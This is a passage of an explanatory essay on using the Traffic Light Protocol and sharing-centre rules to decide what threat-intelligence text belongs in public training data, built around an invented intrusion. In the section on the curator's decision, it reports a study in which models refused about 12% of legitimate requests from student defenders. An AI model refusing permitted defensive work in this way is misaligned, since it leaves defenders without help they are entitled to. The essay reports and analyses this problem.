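# The Traffic Light Protocol and threat-intelligence sharing tiers as guides to what belongs in public training data

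## What threat intelligence is and how it reaches a training corpus

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their behaviour that defenders can use to adapt their defences. Companies, governments and security firms gather it from the break-ins they investigate, then publish some of it and share the rest with a limited circle. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous collections of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, which includes accounts of break-ins. Whoever assembles such a collection has to decide which of those accounts to include.

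### One intrusion and what its investigators know

Suppose that attackers break into Tarnbrook Pumps, an invented manufacturer with nine hundred employees. Tarnbrook's staff log in from home through a remote-access gateway, and the company has not yet installed the maker's fix for a known flaw in that machine. The attackers use the flaw to get inside, copy passwords from a server's memory, log in as ordinary employees and send pump designs to a server they have rented. On the eleventh day they try an administrator account that no employee ever uses. Tarnbrook's security team created the account as a decoy, and any login to it sets off an alarm. The team hires outside investigators, who by the end of the month know this much:

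| Detail | In the Tarnbrook case |
|---|---|
| The victim's name | Tarnbrook Pumps |
| The way in | The flaw in the gateway, and the exact request that triggers it |
| The attackers' servers | One IP address (the numeric address of a machine on the internet) and two domain names |
| File hashes | Fingerprints of two malicious programs, each a short string computed from the file's contents |
| The techniques | Copying passwords from memory, then logging in as real employees |
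| What gave the attackers away | The decoy account |

The servers and the hashes are indicators, machine-readable traces of an attack. Another company can load them into its firewall or antivirus software and find out within minutes whether the same attackers have visited. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual from the US standards agency NIST, give much the same examples and add the subject line of a malicious email. Indicators are exact and easy to use, but they go out of date because attackers can rent another server. When Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared feeds of indicators, they had to assume how long an entry stays valid. They chose a deliberately generous 360 days, where earlier work had allowed 30.

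A technique is a method attackers use, described generally enough to apply beyond one incident. "They copied passwords from memory and logged in as staff" is a technique. The name of the employee whose password they took is not part of it, since the name helps nobody outside Tarnbrook. Johnson and colleagues place techniques between broad tactics and highly detailed procedures, and a report can describe the same act at any of these levels of detail. For example, a report on how attackers got in could warn that they exploit unpatched gateways, or it could include the exact request that triggers the flaw, which a reader could then send to another unpatched gateway.

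Two rows of the table fit the definition of threat intelligence poorly. The victim's name and the decoy account are facts about the defender, although they appear in the same report as the rest. Disclosing them can also do harm, since Tarnbrook may lose customers if it is named, and an attacker who learns about the decoy will avoid it next time. Johnson and colleagues use the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their behaviour in response to a defence. They also reserve the word "intelligence" for information that someone has analysed and put in context. Bouwman and colleagues use it more loosely, to include even a bare list of addresses. The looser sense is the useful one for a corpus, which may contain both kinds of material.

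### Open, shared and paid intelligence

Tarnbrook could keep all of this to itself. The usual argument for sharing is that it allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase Johnson and colleagues borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager. A single company sees only a small part of what attackers are doing, so it depends on what others have seen.

Bouwman and colleagues divide the outside sources into three types. Open intelligence, typically published as lists of indicators, is free to everyone, including attackers. Shared intelligence circulates without payment only among the members of a trusted group, which may be informal or may be an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange what they know. Paid intelligence goes to subscribers, who paid roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year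 in the high-end market they studied. Vendors typically vet these customers so that attackers cannot easily find out that someone has detected them.

Much of what defenders rely on is therefore never meant to appear in public. In a 2019 survey of 1,908 professionals in North America and Britain, which Bouwman and colleagues cite, 44% said their organisation's main source of threat intelligence was a paid one.

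The Tarnbrook case shows why the shared channel is closed. Companies install fixes slowly, and as Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, an attacker who gets hold of a shared report can try the same weakness on systems that nobody has fixed yet. But they also note that restriction leaves companies outside the trusted circle uninformed and unpatched, and attackers can then use those companies' machines against the members.

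One detail can also pass through several channels. In the first week, Tarnbrook might tell its ISAC about the gateway in a document with a handling label that limits who may receive it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is the main set of such labels. In the second month, the investigators' firm might sell its subscribers a longer account. A year later, the firm might post a tidied version on its blog without Tarnbrook's name, and this would be the only one of the three accounts meant for the public web.

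### From a web page to a model

The first step in getting that blog post into a language model is a web crawl, the automated collection of web pages and files. The resulting archive is also called a crawl. The best-known public archive comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It releases a new crawl about once a month, free to download, and its holdings exceed ten petabytes. The November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages.

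Common Crawl's software prioritises sites near the centre of the web's link structure, so a well-known security firm's blog is more likely to be collected than an obscure forum. Common Crawl has no ISAC membership or vendor subscription, so in principle a restricted report should reach it only when someone has posted a copy publicly. Removing a page from the original site does not alter the archived copy, because Common Crawl's raw data files cannot be changed once written.

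A raw crawl is poor material for training. It consists largely of page code, menus, advertisements and repetition, and developers or third parties turn it into a training corpus, the filtered collection of text on which they train a model. FineWeb is a prominent example with unusually full documentation. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, in roughly this order:

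1. A program extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other boilerplate.
2. Basic filters remove adult sites by their addresses, text that is not English, and pages of low quality or heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain, a token being a word or a piece of one.
3. Deduplication removes near-copies within each snapshot, which leaves about 20 trillion.
4. Further filters look at the form of the text, for example the share of very short lines, and bring the total to 15 trillion.
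5. A final step masks email addresses and public IP addresses.

Training adjusts the model to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. In the process, the model learns much of what the text contains.

None of these steps concerns security, but FineWeb's text-quality filters happen to favour techniques over indicators. The Tarnbrook blog post's prose account of the techniques would probably pass untouched. A bare list of indicators would probably be removed, since one filter discards documents in which two thirds or more of the lines are shorter than 30 characters and another discards those in which hardly any line ends in punctuation. A further rule drops any page containing a curly bracket, which would catch many detection rules and machine-readable reports. Inside the prose, the masking step would replace the attackers' IP address but not domain names or hashes.

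They do not check for a handling label either. If a restricted report did turn up on an open page, the pipeline that Penedo and colleagues describe has no step that would exclude it for being restricted, and a label printed in the page's header might be removed along with the menus. FineWeb removes duplicates only within a snapshot, so a page that stays online for a year can enter the corpus several times.

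FineWeb keeps only English, which accounts for about 40% of the text extracted from Common Crawl. *FineWeb2* (2025) starts from the other 60%. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers, and the contents of their corpora are mostly not public. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

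### The curator's decision

A curator, who decides what goes into a corpus, could try to leave out attack detail altogether. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main corpus. The resulting models scored low on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text.

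The implications for security are less clear. The experiment did not cover attack techniques, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A model with web access could read the Tarnbrook post even if the post was not in its training corpus.

Defenders would also bear part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses this field to illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the coding ability that makes a model valuable can also serve an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in an American competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. Defenders use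 the same words as attackers, and the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Those refusals come from how developers train a model to respond, so the figures do not measure what filtering a corpus would do. But a filter would run into the same overlap, because text that teaches a defender how the attackers took Tarnbrook's passwords also teaches an attacker how to take them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a finer method of removing unwanted material. It concedes that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but judges it the safer option for now because the safeguards developers add after the main training are still weak.

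Developers already make decisions of this kind. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and said it had deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from the model. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 still found software vulnerabilities in 79.4% of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80% for the more powerful Mythos 5, but produced working exploits in 4 challenges against Mythos 5's 13. This is loose evidence because the models also differ in other ways, and SecurityWeek describes the choice as one about training directly on offensive tasks, which differs from excluding web pages. Still, the comparison suggests that a generally capable model will have some security skill whatever the curator leaves out.

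A curator who wants to admit some material and exclude the rest needs a boundary, and drawing one from scratch over billions of pages is hard. Even for biology, O'Brien and colleagues took an existing test of hazardous knowledge as their target rather than draw their own boundary. Security has something that looks like a ready-made one. For each incident like Tarnbrook, people who know the details have already decided what to publish, what to share with members and what to sell. A curator could adopt their judgement, admitting what they released to the public and refusing what they restricted.

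Whether that is wise depends on what the boundary protects. A report may be restricted to protect Tarnbrook's reputation, the secrecy of its decoy account, a vendor's income or the safety of companies with unpatched gateways, and only some of these reasons concern what a language model might help an attacker to do. It also depends on whether crawls stay within the boundary in practice, because a corpus that already contains leaked or carelessly posted reports breaches the restrictions even if its curator meant to follow them.

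## Reading and applying a Traffic Light Protocol label

Tarnbrook's security team has to choose a label for its report on the gateway before sending it to its ISAC. Organisations have their own schemes for classifying information, which are not necessarily compatible, as Kopriva notes in *TLP 2.0 is here* (2022). TLP gives them a common set of labels. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which had more than 830 member teams in 113 countries in 2025, maintains the standard. The current version, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* 2.0, is three pages long.

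### The five markings

| Marking | When the originator may use it | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | As for AMBER, when the originator wants to keep the information inside the recipient's organisation | The recipient's organisation |
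| TLP:AMBER | Acting on the information takes support from others, but sharing it beyond the organisations involved carries risk to privacy, reputation or operations | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm |
| TLP:GREEN | The information would raise awareness in the wider community | Peers and partner organisations in that community, but not through public channels |
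| TLP:CLEAR | The information carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse, and the rules for public release allow it | Anyone |

FIRST counts these as four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. The standard defines a client as anyone who receives cybersecurity services from an organisation, so a firm that monitors networks for two hundred companies may pass an AMBER report to any of them that needs it. A community is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust, and it can be as large as all the security practitioners in a country. If the originator does not define the community, recipients should assume it means the whole field of cyber defence.

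This makes GREEN a very wide label, and thousands of strangers may legitimately hold the same GREEN report. A curator still can't treat that report as public, because FIRST forbids recipients to share GREEN information "via publicly accessible channels". Only CLEAR permits open publication. Under NCSC Netherlands' *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, guidance from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, a recipient may, for example, post GREEN information on a closed internet forum but not on a website that anyone can open.

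The CLEAR label removes the objection that a report is confidential, but it does not settle whether a developer may legally copy the text into a training corpus. Recipients may share CLEAR information without restriction "subject to standard copyright rules", and FIRST says it did not design TLP to handle licensing terms.

### What the criteria measure

The criteria for RED and AMBER concern privacy, reputation and operations. For RED, FIRST specifies that these belong to "the organizations involved". Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* used the broader phrase "a party's privacy, reputation, or operations", which could cover a bystander. For AMBER, FIRST does not specify whose they are.

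The exact request that triggers the gateway flaw is hard to label. Once Tarnbrook has repaired its own gateway, publishing the request does the company little harm but endangers others who have not installed the fix. An analyst who reads the criteria narrowly will find no ground for RED and only a doubtful one for AMBER. CLEAR is also out, because somebody could foreseeably misuse the request. That leaves GREEN, which requires only that the information be useful. GREEN keeps the request off the open web but, by default, lets it circulate throughout the cyber defence community.

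Under TLP's wording, danger to third parties therefore matters mainly in the choice between GREEN and CLEAR. Above that line, TLP has no scale for how dangerous information is. An originator can still restrict a report because it is dangerous, since FIRST says only that sources "may" use each label in the circumstances it describes, and lets them add their own restrictions. But an AMBER label alone doesn't show whether a report could embarrass one company or help someone break into a thousand.

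CLEAR has a different weakness as a guide to what is safe. The originator decides what risk is foreseeable, usually on the day of release and for one document at a time, and the standard doesn't require anyone else to review that decision. A security analyst who released a description of a flaw in 2017 would have been thinking of human readers. They could hardly have considered that a language model trained on it and thousands of other descriptions could write the missing code.

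### Who sets the label and where it goes

The originator, which FIRST calls the source, chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the originator's explicit permission. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes three ways to get it. The recipient can ask each time, sign a standing agreement that names the further recipients, or ask the originator to adjust the label by adding a sentence after it, called a caveat.

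Caveats can also tighten a label. Droz (2016) gave two examples in *FIRST TLP v1.0*, slides introducing the first version. One was "TLP Amber, no commercial reuse", and the other limited AMBER to the recipient's own team. Tarnbrook could similarly mark its report "TLP:AMBER, not for training AI models".

In an email or chat message, the label must come directly before the text it covers, and it should also appear in an email's subject line. In a document, it goes in the header and footer of every page, preferably on the right and in at least 12-point type. If only part of a message is sensitive, the sender also marks where that part ends. CISA recommends the same for documents, so one report can contain passages under different labels.

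Some of these rules help a curator who wants to search for labels automatically. FIRST requires written labels to contain no spaces and to stay in their original form in translations, so a search for "TLP:AMBER" should also work on a report in Portuguese or Japanese. In practice the spelling varies. *Traffic Light Protocol*, the guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, puts a space after the colon throughout, and the Dutch guidance has "TLP-AMBER" in one place. A search also produces false positives, because any page that explains the protocol contains all the labels.

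Marks can also contradict each other. A slide deck that CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national response team, prepared for a meeting of the anti-abuse group M3AAWG is marked both "TLP:CLEAR" and "Confidential to M3AAWG Members". The first mark allows anyone to share the slides, but the second restricts them to members. A program that looked only for TLP labels would admit the slides to the training data.

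A missing label is harder to interpret. For spoken discussions, CISA tells participants to assume CLEAR when the speaker gives no label. FIRST's standard has no such default for documents. An unlabelled report on a web page may be intended for everyone, come from an organisation that does not use TLP, or be a copy that has lost its header.

### What force a label has and how long it lasts

The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) describes TLP as "not legally binding" but commits US agencies to follow the labels on information that companies and individuals share voluntarily, except where this conflicts with law or policy. The stated reason is trust. A company that sees its AMBER report shared more widely than its label allows will probably send less next time.

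A contract can make TLP labels binding. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, writes its own version of the labels into its operating rules, so a member who breaks a label also breaks the group's rules. A web crawler's operator has normally agreed to no such rules, and neither has a developer who downloads the crawl. If a report with an AMBER label turns up in their files, TLP alone gives the originator no claim against them, although copyright or confidentiality law might.

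The labels do not override other laws either. FIRST states that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so an agency that receives a request for an AMBER document has to decide it under that law's exemptions. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, limits TLP to sensitive but unclassified information, which excludes state secrets.

Neither version of the standard contains an expiry date or a procedure for lowering a label over time. An AMBER report from 2017 is still AMBER unless its originator has said otherwise, though the server addresses in it probably stopped being useful within months. The company that wrote it may no longer exist, so a recipient who wants to publish it may have nobody to ask for permission. A curator who follows the labels strictly will exclude a lot of old material that can no longer harm anyone.

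### How AMBER changed its meaning

TLP began in Britain. SecurityWeek dates it to 1999 and credits the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a government body. According to FIRST, the aim was to encourage sharing with and among security professionals in the public and private sectors. Other countries adopted the colours, but not always with the same definitions.

AMBER caused the most trouble. US-CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, which contains the American government response team's older definitions, allowed recipients to share AMBER information only with people in their own organisation who needed to know. European response teams used a version that also allowed sharing with customers. An AMBER report that an American company sent to Europe could therefore spread further than the company intended without anyone there breaking a rule. Even the meaning of "organisation" was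 unclear. On one slide, Droz asks "What is my Org?" and offers answers including "My office mates and myself" and "My boss".

FIRST published version 1.0 on 31 August 2016 to end these differences. TF-CSIRT, the European teams' forum, endorsed it, and US-CERT adopted it in place of its own definitions. Version 1.0 followed the European rule on clients, but its one-line summary of AMBER still gave the old American rule, "restricted to participants' organizations".

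FIRST launched version 2.0 in August 2022, and it replaced the previous version from January 2023. The new version mentions clients in the summary itself, gives the narrower meaning its own marking, AMBER+STRICT, and renames WHITE as CLEAR. The meaning of a label on an old document therefore depends on the date and the sender. For example, WHITE on a page from 2018 means what CLEAR means now, and AMBER on an American government report from 2014 corresponds to today's AMBER+STRICT.

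Even with the new marking, an AMBER report can spread as widely as a GREEN one after a few steps, though every recipient obeys the label. Suppose Tarnbrook sends an AMBER report to the investigators' firm, which passes it to a client that also provides security services. If the report is still AMBER, that client may pass it to its own clients, and so on down the chain. CISA's remedy is for the firm to change the label to AMBER+STRICT when it passes the report on, so that it stops with the client.

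The guidance is also unclear on whether a membership body can share AMBER+STRICT information with all its members. CISA says that the managers of an ISAC may pass AMBER information on to members if the originator sent it to the ISAC, but need permission to pass on AMBER+STRICT information. FIRST defines an organisation as something that can be "as broad as all members of an information sharing organization". On that reading, an AMBER+STRICT report could go to the whole membership without further permission. CISA's reading is safer for a recipient, and an originator can avoid the dispute by naming the audience in a caveat.

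### AI tools and the difference between sharing and use

Version 2.0 is still the current standard. In its July to September newsletter, FIRST (2026) announced the most recent addition, a set of optional use cases with guidelines and examples for different situations. The announcement does not mention AI, the standard has no rule on AI tools or training data, and CISA's guide came out two months before ChatGPT.

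The nearest existing rule is CISA's, which says that an organisation may not give AMBER information to its service providers, even those that provide security services, unless the originator agrees. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is a service provider. An analyst who pastes Tarnbrook's AMBER report into the chatbot to get a summary would need Tarnbrook's permission, whether or not the company trains on what users type.

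GREEN is less certain. CISA lets recipients pass GREEN information to their service providers, but if a provider trained a public model on it, the model might repeat parts of it to anyone, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on public channels. *Safe LLM Research Workflow*, a practitioner's manual, says public CLEAR material may be suitable for external AI tools but advises against pasting in victim data, proprietary reports or sensitive incident data.

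Training a model inside one organisation is different, because TLP governs who receives information and sets few limits on how recipients use it. Version 1.0 stated that FIRST had not designed the protocol for "restrictions on action or instrumentation of information". Version 2.0 omits those words but adds no rules on use. CISA notes that a recipient may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organisations, provided it does not share the document with them.

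By that logic, a bank that trained a detection model on AMBER+STRICT reports and kept it for its own security staff could argue that it was only using the reports. The argument would fail if the bank released the model and outsiders could extract the reports' contents from it. Cases between these two leave much room for disagreement, such as a released model that learned a general skill from the reports but could not reproduce any of them.

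### Markings that software can read

FIRST wrote TLP for people and leaves its use in automated exchanges to whoever designs them. The most common format for such exchanges is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), in which each indicator, technique or report is a separate object in a file. The TLP labels are also objects, with fixed identifiers. To mark an indicator GREEN, the sender puts the GREEN label's identifier in one of the indicator's fields.

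STIX also lets a sender label a single field. Tarnbrook could mark an attacker's IP address GREEN and the accompanying description, which names the company, RED. The receiving software can then remove the description before passing the address on. The labels built into STIX 2.1 predate TLP 2.0, so they include WHITE and lack AMBER+STRICT. An extension supplies the TLP 2.0 labels.

Neither a printed label nor a STIX marking limits what a recipient may do with an address, and this can matter as much as who has it. If a company connects to the attackers' server to see what is there, the attackers may notice. The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) deals with this risk. It borrows TLP's colours for a separate scale:

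- PAP:RED allows only actions that nobody outside can detect, such as searching one's own logs.
- PAP:AMBER also allows checks through third parties, for example looking up an address in an online malware database.
- PAP:GREEN allows active steps, such as blocking the server or contacting it.
- PAP:CLEAR, formerly WHITE, sets no limit.

Tarnbrook could use the two protocols together, sharing the server addresses as TLP:GREEN and PAP:RED while its investigators are still watching the attackers. Every defender in the community could search for the addresses, but none should do anything that might reveal the investigation.

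FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP) covers more than TLP does. In its call for participants, FIRST wrote that producers of threat intelligence "need to be able to convey more than just the permitted redistribution". Each IEP is a short machine-readable list of terms in four groups: handling, such as whether to encrypt the information; action, meaning what the recipient may do with it; sharing, which includes the TLP label; and licensing, such as whether the recipient may resell it. Unlike a TLP label, it can also include an end date.

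A colour also cannot show whether the provider of the information wants to be credited. In a 2015 discussion on a mailing list of OASIS, the standards body responsible for STIX, one participant described a company that has found an indicator and wants fellow members of FS-ISAC to see it. The company may want to stay anonymous when the centre passes the indicator to a government or a foreign partner. An IEP policy can include an instruction about whether to credit the provider.

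IEP would be the most informative of these formats for a curator, since a licensing or action term could address AI training directly. But blog posts and PDFs on the open web will seldom come with an IEP policy.

### Labelling the Tarnbrook report

At the end of the first month, Tarnbrook has removed the attackers from its network, but many other companies have not yet repaired their gateways. Tarnbrook's team labels each of the investigators' findings for sharing through its ISAC. It splits the attackers' entry method into two items, the warning and the exact request, because they carry such different risks.

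| Item | Label | Reason | Where a second analyst could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's name | RED | Others can defend themselves without it, and disclosure could cost the company customers | AMBER+STRICT for a supplier whose network connects to Tarnbrook's and who has to check it |
| The warning that attackers are using the gateway flaw | CLEAR | The maker has already announced the flaw and the fix, and a warning gets more owners to install it | GREEN, if Tarnbrook is the only known victim and the warning might identify it |
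| The exact request | AMBER | Defenders need it to detect attempts, but attackers could send it to unrepaired gateways | GREEN, if the risk to strangers does not count under the AMBER criterion |
| The IP address and domain names | GREEN | Any defender can block them, while a public list would prompt the attackers to move | AMBER while investigators watch the servers; CLEAR once the attackers have left them |
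| The file hashes | GREEN | Any defender can search for them | CLEAR for a common malicious program; AMBER for one built specially for Tarnbrook |
| The techniques | CLEAR | They are widely known and contain nothing about Tarnbrook | GREEN, if the description includes the attackers' exact commands |
| The decoy account | RED | It stops working once attackers know about it | AMBER+STRICT for the investigators' firm, whose staff have to recognise it in the logs |

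Most of the disagreements are about timing or level of detail, and the analysts could settle them by talking to each other. But the dispute over the exact request is about what the AMBER criterion means. Both analysts would keep the request off the open web, so their disagreement doesn't affect a curator who admits only CLEAR material. It could determine whether a curator who receives reports through an ISAC may show the request to a supplier.

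The order of the labels is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do with the information. A model that had learned the two RED items, the company's name and its decoy account, would help an attacker against one manufacturer. The exact request has a lower label, but it could help an attacker against every company with an unrepaired gateway.

If Tarnbrook put the whole list in one report under one label, the label would have to be RED to protect the name and the decoy, and the ISAC's members would receive nothing. So the team writes an AMBER report for the ISAC, with the servers and hashes in a GREEN section that members may pass on, and gives the two RED items to the investigators in a meeting. New Zealand's guidance recommends exchanging RED information verbally or in person in most circumstances, but FIRST dropped that advice from version 2.0.

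A year later, the investigators' firm asks to publish its blog post. Tarnbrook agrees to release the techniques, the warning and the old hashes, all without its name, and the firm marks the post CLEAR. Several paragraphs match the AMBER report word for word. Nobody has relabelled that report, so all of it remains AMBER, including the paragraphs now public on the firm's website. If copies of both turn up in a crawl, a curator can take the shared paragraphs from the post. The report also contains the exact request, which Tarnbrook has never agreed to release.

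## How sharing centres decide who receives what

Tarnbrook's team sends its AMBER report to the company's ISAC. The centre's own rules determine who sees the report, whether they learn that it came from Tarnbrook, and whether any of it can later reach the public.

### From a member's report to an alert

FS-ISAC's members are financial firms and their trade associations, so a pump manufacturer could not join. But its 2022 *Operating Rules* are detailed enough to show what would happen to the same report if a bank had written it.

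The bank can submit its report through a web application called Share, by email or directly to the centre's analysts. Software confirms who sent it, extracts the indicators and adds information about them from other databases. An analyst then assesses the report and prepares an alert, which leaves out the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. The centre sends the alert to preset groups, which it may restrict by region, shared interest or membership level.

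The centre wants technical details as well as warnings. Its list of suitable submissions includes non-public vulnerabilities, ways to exploit them and detection rules, so the exact request that opened Tarnbrook's gateway would qualify. Information that anyone can find online doesn't count unless the bank can connect it to one of its own incidents.

Taking out the bank's name removes much of the risk to its reputation, but the request works just as well in an anonymous alert. The rules don't require anyone to reconsider the label at this point, so an AMBER report would normally become an AMBER alert, even if protecting the bank's reputation was the only reason for the label.

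FS-ISAC members may not share AMBER or RED information outside the membership, except that they may give AMBER information to service providers who need it and are contractually bound to keep it confidential. The centre works with CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Europol, but it shares information with government partners only with the originator's explicit permission. Regulators' staff may use the members' channels only if they are authorised and need the information, for example to defend the regulator's own systems. A bank that leaves the centre loses its access but must still obey the AMBER and RED labels on what it received.

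### Limits on use

TLP has few rules on what recipients may do with information, but a centre can add more. Under FS-ISAC's confidentiality terms, a member may use or copy confidential information only where its duties or the law require it, or to reduce risk in its own organisation. CI-ISAC, an Australian centre for critical infrastructure in all sectors, is stricter. Under the sixth version of its operating rules (2026), members may use confidential information only for sharing cyber threat information, and may summarise it only as far as that purpose reasonably requires.

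These terms settle some of the cases that TLP leaves open. A bank that trained a detection model on FS-ISAC alerts for its own security staff could argue that it was reducing its own risk, but it would struggle to argue this if it sold the model. An Australian power company would find either use harder to justify, since training a model is not obviously a way of sharing threat information.

Under CI-ISAC's rules, information that enters the public domain stops being confidential unless a breach of confidentiality put it there. A leaked alert therefore remains confidential for members even when everyone else can read it. A curator who never joined the centre hasn't promised to keep the alert confidential, but has little basis for treating it as information its originator meant to make public.

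### Where the sector versions of TLP differ

FIRST published its standard so that each colour would mean the same thing everywhere, but several centres still write their own definitions. The table compares the standard with FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, CI-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023), read with its operating rules, and the *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, the American centre for retail and hospitality.

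| | Who may receive AMBER outside the recipient's own staff | Who may receive GREEN | Markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Clients that need it | The community, which by default is the whole field of cyber defence | All five |
| FS-ISAC | Service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality | Members, trusted government and infrastructure partners, contracted service providers | Four, with WHITE for CLEAR and no AMBER+STRICT |
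| CI-ISAC | Service providers that have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the centre | Members, partners, government, contracted infrastructure providers | The same four |
| RH-ISAC | Business partners that need it | Peers and partner organisations in the cybersecurity community | All five |

The change from "clients" to "business partners" allows more organisations to receive an AMBER report. A clothing chain seldom provides cybersecurity services, so it has few clients in FIRST's sense and could usually share the report only with its own staff. Under RH-ISAC's wording, the chain could also send it to the company that processes its card payments.

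CI-ISAC, by contrast, does not let a member security firm pass the centre's information to customers who are not members, although FIRST's definition of AMBER allows sharing with clients. The centre added the non-disclosure route for other providers in January 2026. Its rules also mention AMBER+STRICT once, but its list of designations does not include that marking.

Under the designations, anyone may distribute WHITE information without restriction, subject to copyright. But under the operating rules, a member that gives WHITE information to an outside security provider must forbid the provider to pass it on. A curator can reasonably rely on the WHITE label when CI-ISAC itself has posted the document, but should be more careful with a copy from someone else's website.

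Both FS-ISAC and CI-ISAC treat information without a label as AMBER. A program that searches only for labels would miss their unmarked files, because it would have to identify where a file came from to determine that it was restricted.

### How an Australian centre labels each kind of detail

Most TLP guidance describes risks in general terms and leaves it to the originator to apply them. CI-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guidelines* instead assign colours to particular kinds of detail. Applied to the Tarnbrook case, they would produce some different labels from those the company chose:

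| Item | Tarnbrook's label | Label under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's name | RED | GREEN for a named victim; RED if the company has chosen to remain anonymous |
| The warning about the gateway flaw | CLEAR | WHITE |
| The exact request | AMBER | AMBER, as a trace of how attackers entered a member's systems |
| The attackers' servers | GREEN | RED, if the malicious programs took orders from them |
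| The techniques | CLEAR | WHITE in general terms; AMBER or RED for traces of them in a member's systems |
| The decoy account | RED | Not for sharing, as a detail of the company's security controls |

The row on servers is the most instructive. The guidelines mark indicators WHITE when they describe traces that attackers generally leave, but RED when they come from malware that a member has found receiving commands inside its own network, even though the server's address may be the same. The labels probably differ because the second report reveals something about the member and could warn attackers who are still inside.

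Under the guidelines, a report that covers several kinds of detail takes the most restrictive label that applies to any of them. A curator who found such a report in a crawl would know from the label that something in it was sensitive, but not which part.

CI-ISAC also lists ten "member sensitive elements of information" that members must not share outside their own business without the written consent of all parties. The first is technical detail, such as internal addresses and passwords, that could reveal a weakness in the member's systems and would help an attacker. Most of the others concern legal, regulatory or reputational matters, such as evidence of blatant neglect, possible breaches of Australian law and any ransom the member paid or considered paying. A language model trained on details of the ransom would be of little use to someone planning a break-in.

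CI-ISAC's rules require a member that receives such information by accident to destroy it and discreetly tell the owner. A developer could likewise delete the file from a corpus, but a model already trained on the file may have retained some of its contents.

The guidelines carry a GREEN label on every page, but the centre has put them on its public website. A curator who went only by labels would reject them, along with anything else an organisation had published without updating the header.

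### Membership levels

Sharing centres classify both their information and their members, and people call both kinds of category "tiers". A TLP label limits where a piece of information may go, while a membership level determines which services an organisation receives for its fee. Members at several levels can receive the same AMBER alert.

FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits* lists nine levels, which depend on a firm's industry and on its assets, revenue or assets under management. Its chart for 2025 gives each level a number of user accounts for Share and a set of other benefits:

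| Level | Share accounts | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 8 | 1 | Basic membership, for North American institutions only |
| Tier 7 | 3 | More accounts, again only in North America |
| Tier 6 | 4 | The option to buy an automated feed of indicators |
| Tier 5 | 10 | Regional threat briefings twice a month |
| Tier 4 | 25 | Eligibility for the committees that set the sector's threat levels |
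| Tier 3 | 50 | The automated feed at no extra charge, and a monthly meeting of security chiefs |
| Tier 2 | 75 | More accounts and conference passes |
| Tier 1 | 100 | A team that coordinates statements to the media in a crisis |
| Tier S | Unlimited | The most conference passes |

The descriptions of Tiers S to 4 all list the same alerts, technical reports and profiles of attackers. A larger bank mainly gets more accounts, more meetings and easier ways to load indicators into its systems. This makes sense for a membership body, since a bank with two hundred security staff needs more accounts than a credit union with two.

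Level can still affect what a member sees. FS-ISAC may limit an alert to certain levels, and American community institutions with assets under $1 billion can choose a separate arrangement under which they receive only critical notices. But the published criteria are the firm's size and type, not how dangerous the information is or how well the firm keeps secrets. A curator who learned that only Tier 1 banks had received a document would therefore know very little about the harm it could do.

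### Two routes to the public

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, has a routine for releasing some of what its members see. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit organisation, runs it. CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* describes three free products for people outside:

- Security advisories typically appear on the CIS website or portal within 72 hours of going to members.
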